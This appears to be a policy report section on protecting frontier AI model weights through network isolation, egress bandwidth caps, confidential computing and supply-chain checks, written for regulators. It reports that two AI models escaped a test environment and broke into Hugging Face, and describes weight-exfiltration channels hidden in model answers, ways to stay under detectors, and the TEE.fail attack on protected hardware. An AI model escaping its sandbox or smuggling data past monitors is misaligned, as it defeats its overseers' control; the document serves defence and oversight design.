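Guards cannot stop someone from stealing model weights remotely, but the copied file still has to leave through the network. An operator can therefore remove most outgoing connections and make the remaining ones too slow to transfer a file that large.

### Segments, air gaps and one-way links

Segmentation divides a network into segments, such as NIST's four zones, and puts a controlled crossing between them, usually a firewall. The firewall allows only connections on a permitted list, so an intruder who takes over a researcher's laptop can't go straight to the storage servers. But the firewall's own software can have flaws, and its owner can set it up wrongly.

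A network is air-gapped when it has no connection, wired or wireless, to outside networks. Data gets in or out only when someone carries it on a drive, so the rules have to cover drives too.

A one-way link, or data diode, has a light transmitter at one end of a fiber and a receiver at the other, with nothing to carry a signal back. A training site can use an inbound link to take in data without opening a path out. The sender gets no confirmation that the data arrived intact, so it has to send extra copies or error-correcting codes. An outbound link can export logs without letting anyone send commands in, but it could carry model weights out as fast as it carries logs. A one-way link alone can't serve a chatbot, which has to receive questions and return answers.

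Events in 2026 strengthened the case for removing connections altogether, because a network has to contain models with strong hacking abilities as well as keep thieves out. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It later raised the number of compromised services to four. The models had used a previously unknown flaw to get out of a sealed environment, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Security experts quoted in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) thought standard restrictions on internet access may no longer hold models with the strongest hacking abilities.

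OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* objects that "airgap" is underspecified for AI services, which have to connect to users. The company prefers flexible isolation that lets systems work offline. The term is indeed unclear, since the SL5 Standard calls its network air-gapped even though the network can join several sites over encrypted links. A license should therefore list the connections it forbids, because two operators could read "air-gapped" very differently.

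### Traffic inside the cluster

Ordinary segmentation works because most office traffic is light enough to inspect, but training traffic is too heavy for that. After each training step, the copies of a model running on different groups of accelerators must exchange their proposed changes to the weights. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate that each copy of a model with 671 billion parameters sends and receives about 1.3 terabytes per step, with a step taking around 10 seconds. They round this to 100 gigabytes a second for each node (a tightly linked group of accelerators). A 72-accelerator node answering users' requests would send only about 1.4 megabytes a second, roughly 70,000 times less.

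A cluster of 1,400 training nodes would exchange more than a million gigabits a second. Inspecting all of that traffic would take about 11,000 devices that each handle 100 gigabits a second, and any delay they added would leave expensive chips idle. The inspection would also find little, because the traffic consists of long streams of numbers and a device can't easily tell a legitimate update from a piece of the weights.

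Operators can divide the fast network coarsely by giving each training job its own group of servers and blocking traffic between groups at the switches. Within a group, though, an intruder on one server may be able to reach all the others. Operators have to inspect traffic closely at the group's connections to storage, users and administrators, which carry much less data than the fast network.

### The management network

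The management network needs its own rules because it bypasses the other rules. If every server's baseboard management controller sits on one shared network and accepts the same password, an intruder who takes over one controller can soon take over thousands. A firewall between the computing and storage zones won't stop an intruder from moving between them if the management network connects to both.

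A license could set these conditions:

- The management network has its own switches and cables, with no route to the internet or the office network.
- Controllers accept commands only from a few locked-down administrators' machines and never from each other.
- Each row of racks is a separate segment with its own passwords, so a stolen password exposes one row.
- A second administrator approves any command that affects more than a set number of servers.
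- Limits on outgoing data apply here as they do everywhere else.

These rules slow repairs. Engineers can't fix faults from home, so the operator needs qualified staff on site at night or a second secure control room elsewhere. The approval rule for large commands also needs an exception for emergencies, such as a cooling failure that requires staff to shut down a whole hall at once.

### The SL5 Standard's Weight Enclaves

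Thiergart and colleagues put one isolated network inside another. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to outside networks and supports a developer's research, training and internal use of models. It contains Weight Enclaves, which hold the most sensitive models and every system that needs direct access to their weights. Each enclave is confined to a single facility.

Only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed can run in an enclave. The signature proves that someone approved the code and that nobody has changed it since, but a reviewer can still approve harmful code by mistake. Testing and signing all of this software would slow research, so the draft reduces the delay by moving other work outside the enclaves. For example, experiments that AI models carry out run in confined areas of the outer network.

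The last barrier is a physical cap on how fast data can leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce it, so that it holds even if an attacker has defeated the software undetected. The crudest version would be a slow serial cable, whose maximum speed the computers at either end can't raise. Anything too large to send under the cap must leave on encrypted drives under physical guard.

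The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave. Where they aren't, the draft tells operators to use other controls. Operators can also reduce this outgoing data by summarizing experimental results inside the enclave, or by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before sending them.

### How long a theft takes

The idea dates back to at least 2024, when Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggested limiting the total data uploaded from the servers that run a model. The time needed to copy the weights, in seconds, is the file size in bits (8 trillion per terabyte) divided by the link speed in bits per second.

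| Outgoing speed, per second | Time to send 1 terabyte | Text the link could carry, per second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits | 80 seconds | 6 billion tokens |
| 16 megabits | 5.8 days | 1 million tokens |
| 1 megabit | 93 days | 62,500 tokens |
| 10 kilobits | 25 years | 625 tokens |

A token is a word or part of a word, and the last column uses Sarbakysh and Moskvin's figure of two bytes per token. At 10 kilobits a second, stealing a model would take longer than any model is likely to stay valuable. The link could still carry about a dozen conversations at 50 tokens a second, which is enough for a small research team reading results but not for a public service.

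A service that legitimately sends 16 megabits a second needs a cap at least that high, and an attacker who controlled the whole link could steal a one-terabyte model in under six days. Larger services need higher caps, which allow faster theft. The post *Text compression can help secure model weights*, about a paper by Roy Rinberg and colleagues, roughly estimates that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day. A cap that let all of that text through would delay the theft of such a model by only a day.

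A thief could also compress the weights before sending them out. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, argue that this greatly increases the risk of theft. Shrinking the file to a quarter of its size would cut each transfer time in the table by three-quarters. The regulator should base the cap on the smallest version that would still be useful to a thief, and recheck the cap as compression improves.

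A thief who uses the whole link leaves no room for customers' answers, and customers would complain within minutes, alerting the operator. A careful thief would use only the spare capacity. If the service averages 8 megabits a second under a 16-megabit cap, a thief could send out a terabyte in about 12 days using the spare 8 megabits, without displacing any answers. The operator needs some spare capacity for busy periods, but any increase also lets a thief send data out faster.

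### Slowing a leak from a public service

Operators can lower the cap on outgoing data by compressing the model's answers. *Text compression can help secure model weights* reports that, in experiments, a small language model adapted to the subject of the conversation compressed chatbot text to about 9 percent of its size without losing any of the text. If the cap were lowered by the same proportion, stealing the weights would take about 11 times as long. Asking a model to restate its answers to math and coding problems as briefly as possible cut them to about 3 percent of their size, but the user no longer got the original wording.

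In the most extreme method, a small model outside the barrier sent ten yes-or-no questions to a larger one inside, so only ten bits of answers had to leave. This recovered 23 to 72 percent of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones, which is too unreliable for a commercial product. Compression is also less effective for images. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests on a two-node cluster, generating one image every two seconds produced bursts of 700 kilobytes a second, while text summaries requested at the same rate stayed well below that.

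Another approach checks the model's answers for hidden data. An attacker inside the servers could encode pieces of the weights in the choice of words and collect them by posing as an ordinary customer. To detect this, a second server can rerun the request and compare the results. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that this limited the leak to 0.5 percent or less with few false alarms. If that fraction held on a 16-megabit-per-second link, the hidden channel would carry at most 80 kilobits a second, and stealing a terabyte would take more than three years.

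The check can block suspicious answers, but an attacker may learn to stay below its threshold. A language model picks words partly at random, and a number called the seed determines those picks. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test that an operator can apply after every response without the risk of a false alarm building up over time. The test quickly caught attackers who did not know the seed. Some attackers who knew the seed sent a few hundredths of a bit per token and went undetected for 250 responses.

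At a leak rate of 0.03 bits per token, a 72-accelerator node running at full speed would need about 12 years to leak a terabyte. A 256-bit encryption key would leak in about 8,500 tokens, the length of a few long answers. Output checks and bandwidth caps protect large files but not short secrets such as keys, which have to stay off the servers that generate answers.

### What developers have done

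Anthropic has described its limits on outgoing data in the most detail. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) reported "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the environments that hold weights, and called them more experimental than the company's other measures. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to become low enough to make stealing weights undetected very difficult, and said that air-gapped networks might one day be necessary. An early benefit was that setting the limits forced staff to find out which data was leaving and why.

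Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists limits on outgoing data first among ten notable controls. It claims that they make the theft of multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect, but not that they prevent it. Neither document gives a number. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report again lists such limits among ten controls but redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which six. In all three reports, the company's protections are not meant to stop the most capable state attackers.

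Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in April 2026. It announced on August 31 that, as part of this effort, it had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so staff must permit each necessary connection. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes the same approach in the company's research environments, with a short list of permitted connections. Blocking by default reduces the number of routes out, but a permitted connection can still run at full speed unless the operator also caps it.

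According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the Hugging Face break-in led the company to pause some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and network controls. It held back one large run for longer and restarted it on August 28. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that the company removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and that the work was costly and delayed research.

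These are the companies' own accounts, and they are hard to judge without published figures, because "bandwidth controls" could mean a cap of 1 megabit or 100 gigabits. Companies have some reason to keep the figures secret, since an attacker who knows the exact threshold can plan around it. A licensing agency could receive the figures confidentially and test the caps with a dummy file.

### Training across several sites

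Developers that can't get enough power in one place may want to train one model at several sites. The links between sites have to carry updates about as large as the model, so a cap on outgoing data low enough to keep the weights from being copied out would also stop the training. At 1 megabit a second, sending one 1.3-terabyte update would take about four months.

A training method called DiLoCo reduces the number of updates by having each site train separately for a while before exchanging results. Sarbakysh and Moskvin exchanged updates every 500 steps and cut the traffic between two nodes from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their model had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. Even a hundredfold cut doesn't remove the conflict with limits on outgoing data, because each exchange still sends a file roughly the size of the model's weights.

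Thiergart and colleagues forbid direct network connections between enclaves at different sites. As a speculative example, they suggest that for some kinds of training, sites could exchange updates once a day on encrypted drives. At 10 seconds a step, each site would run 8,640 steps between exchanges, about 17 times the interval in the DiLoCo test. A developer would have to show that a frontier model still learns well with exchanges this rare. The couriers and drives would also become targets.

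The alternative is to permit a fast encrypted link and treat the sites at both ends as one enclave. For links elsewhere in the SL5 Network, the draft requires at least two encryptors in series, from different manufacturers, so that the data stays encrypted even if an attacker knows a secret flaw in one product. The encryptors must meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic equipment. The draft notes that encryptors certified by the National Security Agency may be better if the government makes them available.

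*Open Questions* leaves unresolved whether this is enough against a top-priority state operation. The argument for allowing such links is that good encryption protects data even when an enemy records all of it, but a state may instead attack the equipment by corrupting both suppliers, stealing keys or taking control of a computer at one end. A fast link would then let the weights out in minutes, because no low data-rate cap would back up the encryption. A regulator facing OC5 attackers should prohibit these links until independent testers have examined a working design. Against OC4 attackers, allowing links with two encryptors and equally strong security at both ends may be a reasonable risk, especially if a prohibition would push developers to build one enormous site that a single strike could disable.

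Using two encryptors in series also makes the link less reliable, because a secure encryptor fails closed, meaning that it stops all traffic when it breaks. If each one works 99.9 percent of the time, two would interrupt the link for about 17 hours a year, twice as long as one. Spare pairs would reduce the interruptions, but the draft does not yet specify how to arrange them.

### Conditions for a training enclave and a public service

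In the earlier draft threat, the training campus faces an attacker who has a year. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take at least that long if the total outgoing rate stayed below about 254 kilobits a second. If the attacker can compress the model to a quarter of its size, the cap falls to about 63 kilobits a second, an eighth of what the AI Diffusion Rule's six-month test implied. The cap has to apply to the combined rate of all exits, because an attacker could otherwise send part of the file through each of a hundred slow links.

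A public inference service can't operate under that limit, so its license would have to rely more on detection and a fast response.

| Condition | Training enclave | Public inference service |
|---|---|---|
| Outside connections | None to the internet | A gateway that passes only requests and answers |
| Software | Tested and signed before it runs | The same, with fewer changes between releases |
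| Total outgoing rate | Low enough that copying the compressed weights takes a year | Peak demand plus a small margin, with answers compressed |
| Checks on outgoing data | Two people approve each large export | A second server reruns a sample of answers |
| Response to an alarm | Stop all exports until staff find the cause | Cut off the affected servers automatically, then investigate |
| Movement of whole models | Encrypted drives under guard | Into the site only |
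| Management network | Isolated and capped | Isolated and capped |

The regulator can set the required response time based on the cap on outgoing data. With a cap of 16 megabits per second, a service that cuts off a thief within a day of the first stolen byte loses at most 17 percent of a one-terabyte file. With a cap of one gigabit per second, the thief could copy the whole file in a little over two hours, so software would have to detect the theft and cut the connection without waiting for a person.

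A tight cap on outgoing data at the training site fully protects a model only until the developer copies it to a public service. The enclave's strictest rules therefore matter most for unreleased models and checkpoints, and a developer that trains and serves models on one campus should keep its training and serving networks separate. If theft of a released model would cause severe harm, the license may have to limit how many sites can serve it and how much traffic each site can send, even if some customers have to wait.

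## Protecting model weights while they are in use

A cap on outgoing data slows the theft of model weights but doesn't stop someone inside the network from reading them. Encryption can stop this while the weights are at rest (in storage) or in transit (moving across a network), and operators routinely encrypt data in both states. When the weights are in use (being processed), accelerators need a readable copy because they can't run a large model on encrypted data at a useful speed. That copy may stay in memory for weeks during a training run or while the model is serving the public.

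Several parties could read model weights while they are in use on an ordinary server. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, list the host operating system, the software that divides a server into virtual machines, other customers on the same machine and anyone with physical access.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing keeps data readable only inside a protected area of the hardware. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that confidential computing separates whoever runs the chip from the manufacturer that secures it and the customer who controls the data.

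On Nvidia's accelerators, the protected area also covers part of the host processor, the Intel or AMD chip that sends the accelerator its work. Nvidia's protection cannot operate without the host processor's, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). A protected machine gets and uses the weights in six steps, each of which requires trust in someone:

1. The factory fuses a private signing key into each accelerator, and software can't read it, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The host processor has its own key. The operator has to trust both manufacturers to keep no copies.
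2. As the machine starts, it records a cryptographic fingerprint of its firmware, operating system and other software. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint. The operator has to trust the built-in code that takes the first measurement.
3. The machine signs a report of these fingerprints, called an attestation, and a verifier compares them with approved values. Nvidia and Intel both run verification services, and an operator that uses one has to trust it. A match shows which software is running, but that software may still have flaws.
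4. A key broker decides whether to release the key that decrypts the weights. In the example that Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a NIST draft, built with an encrypted model, a separate key management system applies its own rules before handing over the key. The broker then encrypts that key so that only the attested machine can open it. Everyone has to trust the people who write the release rules.
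5. The machine decrypts the weights and computes with them. The host processor encrypts its protected memory, but the accelerator only blocks outside access to its own, according to Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*. The operator has to trust the chip designers and anyone who can physically reach the hardware.
6. The machine encrypts traffic between the host and the accelerators, and between up to eight accelerators. Yin and Wang found that customers sharing a server can't verify the software that controls the switches between accelerators. They have to trust the server's owner for that part.

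Cloud customers use confidential computing to keep secrets from the company that owns the machines. A developer with its own cluster can use it to let administrators and repair staff work on the machines without being able to read the weights. But it does not protect against an employee who can both approve new software and change the rules for releasing the decryption keys. A license should therefore require different people to run the servers, approve the software and control the keys.

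### How much it slows the work

Confidential computing has become more practical since RAND's 2024 report. Tests published in 2026 show that it works on Nvidia's Blackwell B200 and B300 chips, often with a modest slowdown. In the table, slowdown means reduced output for inference and longer steps for training.

| Work and model | Hardware | Slowdown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a dense model with 41 billion parameters | Eight B200s | 13% (24% with 8-bit arithmetic) | Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 |
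| Training a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters | Eight B200s | 11% | Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 |
| Inference, MiniMax-M2.7 | Eight B200s | About 3% (14% when answers are short) | Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 |
| Inference, Qwen3-8B, unmodified software | One B200 | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 |
| Inference, Qwen3.5-397B | B300 server | 1–7.5% | NVIDIA, 2026 |
| Inference, Qwen3.6-27B, default settings | B300 | 13% | Yin and Wang, May 2026 |
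| Inference, Qwen3.6-35B, default settings | B300 | 25% | Yin and Wang, May 2026 |

In confidential mode, accelerators do arithmetic at almost exactly their normal speed. The delay comes from moving data and sending commands, both of which the machine has to encrypt. Yin and Wang measured one connection from host to accelerator at 11 gigabytes a second in this mode, down from 55. Common AI software makes the delay worse because it sends data in many small pieces and is designed as if the transfers could overlap. In one test, changing a single setting recovered 57 percent of the lost speed.

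All three groups work for companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing, but their results show the same cause of the delay. An operator that turns on the protection without adapting its software may lose a third of its output, but adapting the software may reduce that loss to a few percent. A license could give operators several months to adapt their software before requiring the protection for inference.

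Training is a harder case. At the measured rates, a 100-day run would take 11 to 13 days longer, but those rates come from a single server with eight accelerators. In a frontier cluster, network equipment normally reads and writes accelerator memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this, so data moving between servers has to pass through the slower encrypted path on the host. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure this slowdown, which could far exceed 13 percent.

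TDISP, a new industry standard, would restore direct transfers inside the protected area, but the tested equipment did not support it yet. Confidential mode also disables some tools for diagnosing slow programs, because they could leak protected data. Losing these tools matters more in research than in a finished service.

### The SL5 Standard's requirements for accelerators

The SL5 Standard's *Security Architecture Overview* calls for accelerators that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host, taps the links between chips, or physically attacks the hardware. Each accelerator would control access to its own memory, run only authorized code, and resist tampering wherever it holds unencrypted data.

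A companion page, *Cryptographic Protection*, specifies that an accelerator receives encrypted data, blocks the host's access to its memory and only then decrypts the data. The accelerator must encrypt the results before restoring the host's access. Accelerators in a Weight Enclave must also encrypt everything they send one another.

Blackwell encrypts these links but doesn't meet the other requirements. According to the overview, its memory isolation and code checks depend on the host processor's protection. A flaw in an Intel or AMD processor can therefore expose weights on an Nvidia accelerator. Chip vendors also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to stop, according to the overview.

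The overview identifies another gap in current chips. An attacker might combine several authorized operations to do something that nobody authorized. For example, one permitted program might copy weights into the space reserved for results, and another might export the results. The overview suggests two possible solutions:

- Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the host processor from the parts that need to be trusted. The accelerator isolates its own memory, and its firmware attests to the sequence of tasks.
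- Developers could run only large combined programs that reviewers have verified cannot leak data, alone or together. This needs no help from chipmakers but makes the developer's software more complicated.

The standard's *Open Questions* asks whether either approach is practical for training and research.

Newer chips may close only part of the gap. VentureBeat describes encryption across a whole rack in Nvidia's Rubin NVL72, the successor to Blackwell's rack-scale system. That would protect many more links than Blackwell's encryption, which covers at most eight accelerators. But encrypting links does not make an accelerator independent of its host or protect it from someone who opens the server. A regulator should assume that Rubin has both weaknesses until independent tests show otherwise.

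### Attacks on protected hardware

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented recent attack, which shows why both weaknesses matter. The attack, first disclosed in October 2025, uses less than $1,000 of equipment, much of it available secondhand. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, estimates that the attack takes about 15 minutes.

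The researchers extracted the key that an Intel processor uses to prove its identity, even though Intel's system rated the machine as fully trusted. They could use that key to sign false attestations. They then used a report from an accelerator in a different computer to pass Nvidia's attestation check while running AI programs with no protection. They also extracted signing keys from a protected area on a recent AMD processor.

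They did not copy weights out of an accelerator's memory. But a thief who already had the encrypted weights could use a false attestation to make a key broker release the decryption key to an unprotected machine.

Two other attacks disclosed in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, also required physical access but worked only on an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. TEE.fail works on current servers. Intel (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the newer Xeon 6 among the affected platforms. The Blackwell tests by Asad and Grunseid and by Yin and Wang ran on servers with Xeon 6 chips.

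Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop attacks that require physical access. Intel told the researchers that it cannot fix the weakness with an update to existing processors, and the forum post reports that AMD plans no firmware update. The vendors' position is reasonable for a cloud provider with good guards, but much less reassuring at a site where the attacker may have recruited a technician.

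Researchers have also looked for weaknesses in Nvidia's protection that can be exploited without opening the machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a set of conference slides, calls the technology a major step forward but reports that it leaves some information about the host's messages to the accelerator unencrypted. This leak is much less serious than a stolen key. The slides add that proprietary components make the system hard to analyze, so a lack of published attacks is weak evidence that it is secure.

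### Why the chips and the building depend on each other

The equipment for the TEE.fail attack fits within the budget RAND assumes for amateur attackers. The main obstacle for an attacker is physical access to the server, which only the building and its staff can prevent. Confidential computing is designed to protect against an intruder who takes over the operating system remotely, which physical security cannot stop.

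| Attacker at an invented site | Confidential computing | Building security |
|---|---|---|
| A remote intruder controls a server's operating system | Keeps the weights unreadable | No effect |
| An administrator tries to read memory from the control room | Keeps the weights unreadable | No effect |
| A technician spends 15 minutes alone with an open server | May fail | A second person watches the work |
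| A thief extracts a key from a processor bought elsewhere | Accepts the false attestation | No effect |

The key broker can stop the thief in the last row, although neither protection does. Chuang and colleagues recommend approving specific processors in places known to be secure and sending secrets only to those. The list of approved hardware would also have to identify each accelerator, because the attack used an attestation from an accelerator in another computer.

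The list also has to account for repairs. A server sent away for repair could sit unwatched in a workshop for weeks, and a thief could extract its key there. The broker should remove a machine from the list whenever someone opens it without a witness or takes it off site. The machine could return to the list after staff check its hardware and firmware and replace any part whose key a thief could have extracted.

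Even with all of this, an attacker could exploit a flaw in approved software on an approved machine to send out the weights, so facilities still need bandwidth caps.

### Two texts a license could cite

In May 2026, ETSI, a European standards organization, published *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033). The specification uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Most of its stronger protections for weights in use are only recommended.

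| Mandatory | Recommended |
|---|---|
| Start-up checks that block altered software | Checking a model's integrity before it runs |
| Debugging ports disabled after manufacture | Decryption only on a machine with a designated accelerator |
| No remote access with full administrator rights | A protected link between host processor and accelerator |
| Isolated environments for processing models | Isolation in hardware instead of software |

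The committee's chair called the requirements "concrete and actionable" in Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. That description fits the requirement on debugging ports, which an inspector can test. The requirement for "isolated environments" is much vaguer, and a platform could comply using software that an administrator can bypass. The annexes describe how confidential computing works but do not require it. A license that cites the specification should make the table's recommendations mandatory for frontier weights.

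A developer that sends a model to a customer's data center has no technical way to enforce its contract there. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that lets the developer set the conditions for decrypting the weights.

*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a machine obtains the key to decrypt model weights. The receiving machine asks a key broker for a single-use challenge and must include it in its attestation, so an old attestation can't be reused. The broker checks the signatures and confirms that the certificates haven't been revoked, then encrypts the key for that particular machine. The developer can withdraw permission later, which would stop the broker from releasing the key again but wouldn't help if a thief had already copied the decrypted weights.

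OPAQUE reported running the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. But the public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program together on an ordinary computer, using synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The test suite's 91 checks also use synthetic certificates and skip verifying the accelerator's signature. Passing them is useful evidence that the code follows its own rules, but it doesn't show that any particular data center can protect a model.

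The manifest shares the weakness that TEE.fail exposed, because a broker can't distinguish a genuine signature from one made with a stolen key. Pogorelec notes that OPAQUE acknowledges this. A regulator could now adopt developer-set conditions, but should require a test on the licensed hardware before accepting the manifest as proof of compliance.

### Which duties could start now

Operators can buy equipment that meets some requirements today. Others depend on chips that may not exist for years.

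| Duty | When a license could require it |
|---|---|
| Secure start-up and disabled debugging ports | At once |
| Encrypted storage, with keys released only to attested machines on an approved list | At once |
| Separate staff for servers, software approval and keys | At once |
| Confidential computing for inference | After a few months to adapt the software |
| Confidential computing for training | After a trial across many servers |
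| Accelerators that protect their memory from the host | When suitable chips are available |
| Accelerators and host processors that resist physical attack | When suitable chips are available |

The rule for inference should allow more than one design. A paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes both accelerators with built-in protection and accelerators connected to a protected area on the host processor. A rule that required Nvidia's version of built-in protection would exclude developers that use other chips. If a developer used the second design, the regulator would have to check whether it protects weights in the accelerator's own memory.

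A license could set a future date for the last two rows. The license binds the operator, so it can influence chipmakers only by limiting what operators may install. For example, a law passed in 2027 might say that from 2031 licensed sites may install only accelerators that isolate their own memory, and from 2034 only hardware that also resists physical attack. Chips installed earlier could stay.

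A single developer that asks for an expensive feature years in advance may not persuade a vendor to build it. If every licensed buyer had to have the feature by the same date, vendors would know they could sell it, and no developer would fall behind its competitors by waiting for it.

If no suitable chip arrives in time, the regulator would have to stop construction or waive the rule, and vendors who expected a waiver would have little reason to invest. Resistance to physical attack is a less certain goal than memory isolation. Chuang and colleagues note that server processors gave up some protections when protected memory grew from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, and that restoring them at this scale needs more research. The deadline for memory isolation can be earlier because Ascend-CC has already demonstrated a design.

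A fixed fallback would be more credible than a waiver. If no chip had passed the tests by one year before the deadline, operators could keep installing older designs, but only with extra physical protection, such as sealed racks and two people present whenever a rack is opened. These measures should cost enough that operators still prefer a compliant chip once one is on sale. If only one vendor passed, the regulator might keep the fallback open for a while to stop that vendor from overcharging.

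The regulator would also have to publish the tests several years ahead and give independent laboratories access to the proprietary firmware. Vendors may resist sharing firmware because it contains trade secrets and a leak could help attackers. Testing under confidentiality agreements would reduce that risk. A vendor that still refused could sell its chips to unlicensed sites.

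## Checking hardware and firmware before a cluster starts work

A chip's protections may be useless if someone altered the chip, or the board around it, before delivery. An attacker can also replace a device's firmware, the built-in software that starts it and controls its basic functions. Either change bypasses the site's physical and network defenses from the day it opens. A license can therefore require the operator to check its equipment before loading any model weights.

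### From the chip factory to the rack

A server passes through many companies. One designs the accelerator, another makes the chip, a third may package it with memory, and a contract manufacturer solders the chip to a board. The server maker adds host processors, network cards and a baseboard management controller (BMC), and loads the firmware. An integrator fills the racks, and a carrier delivers them, perhaps after weeks in a warehouse. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a paper on the security of brain implants and similar devices, warns that tampering at any of these points can be invisible to the buyer.

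| Stage | What an attacker could do | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Add a hidden circuit to the design files | Independent review before manufacture |
| Chip manufacture | Alter the circuit | Taking sample chips apart, layer by layer |
| Board assembly | Add or replace a part | X-rays and a parts list |
| Firmware loading | Install hostile firmware | Comparison with a known-good version |
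| Shipping and storage | Swap a device for a look-alike | Seals, serial numbers and attestation |
| Installation and repair | Swap parts or change firmware on site | A witness and a repeat of the checks |

A malicious change to a chip's design affects every chip made from it, including chips sold to buyers who might detect the change. Tampering with a shipment takes less skill and can target one buyer. Changes made earlier in the supply chain are harder to find, and *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) warns that flaws introduced before manufacture can go unnoticed until the chips are in use. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), a hidden circuit in an accelerator could corrupt a model, insert a backdoor or leak information. No such circuit is publicly known to have been found in a commercial AI accelerator.

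Other parts may be easier targets. Altered network cards and switches could copy or block the traffic between servers. An altered BMC could install hostile firmware on its server. Power and cooling controllers need checking too. *Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets in October 2026 and raised the temperature. The firm advises data center developers to find out where their power, cooling, control and network equipment comes from, who programs and services it, and who owns each vendor.

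### The checks in order

The main US guide to supply chain security is NIST SP 800-161. It covers purchasing, shipping and inspection, and Thiergart and colleagues base most of their supply chain controls on it. A full set of checks could run as follows:

1. The operator buys only from suppliers that have passed a security review, and its contracts pass the same duties on to subcontractors. Thiergart and colleagues extend this scrutiny to fourth- and fifth-party suppliers.
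2. The manufacturer lists every chip and firmware version on each board and supplies reference images, so that inspectors can spot a part that doesn't belong.
3. Equipment travels in numbered, tamper-evident packaging, and each carrier signs for it.
4. Staff match serial numbers against a list that the manufacturer sent separately. Labels are easy to copy, so this catches only careless substitutions.
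5. Each device verifies the digital signature on its firmware, and staff compare the firmware's fingerprint with a known-good value.
6. Each device proves its identity with a key that the factory built into it.
7. Inspectors X-ray some boards and take others apart.
8. The cluster runs for a trial period without real weights.

The fifth check has its own standard, NIST SP 800-193, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, and Regenscheid (2018) recommends it to buyers as well as manufacturers. The standard's three aims are protection, detection and recovery, according to OpenPROT's *Firmware Resiliency*, part of an open specification for security chips. A device should block unauthorized firmware, detect changes and be able to restore a good version. The start-up check begins with a root of trust, a component the rest of the machine relies on without checking. It verifies the first piece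 of firmware, and the machine then verifies each later piece before running it, as Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* explains. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cautions that this kind of check does not fully resist physical attacks.

For the sixth check, many devices use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the industry group DMTF. A verifier sends the device a fresh random number. The device returns a certificate from its maker and signs the number together with its firmware's fingerprints. This resembles the attestation a machine performs before receiving a decryption key, but can also cover network cards and other devices that never hold a complete model. The verifier should be a separate machine, because an altered BMC could falsely report that everything had passed.

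### How many boards to inspect

Inspecting boards by hand is slow, so operators usually inspect a sample. Suppose an attacker has altered 10 boards out of 100,000, and inspectors choose 1,000 at random. Each altered board has a 99 percent chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all ten are left out is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90 percent, so the inspectors have only about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one. They would have to inspect about 26,000 boards to have a 95 percent chance.

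| Altered boards in 100,000 | Chance that inspecting 1,000 finds at least one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95,000 |
| 10 | 10% | 26,000 |
| 100 | 63% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 300 |

These figures assume that inspectors recognize every altered board they see. If they recognize only half, the chance of finding one of the ten falls to about 5 percent, and a 95 percent chance requires about 52,000 inspections.

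Taking a board apart usually destroys it, so dismantling 26,000 boards worth an assumed $30,000 each would cost $780 million. X-rays leave the board intact, but at 15 minutes a board, ten machines running day and night would need 27 days to scan them all.

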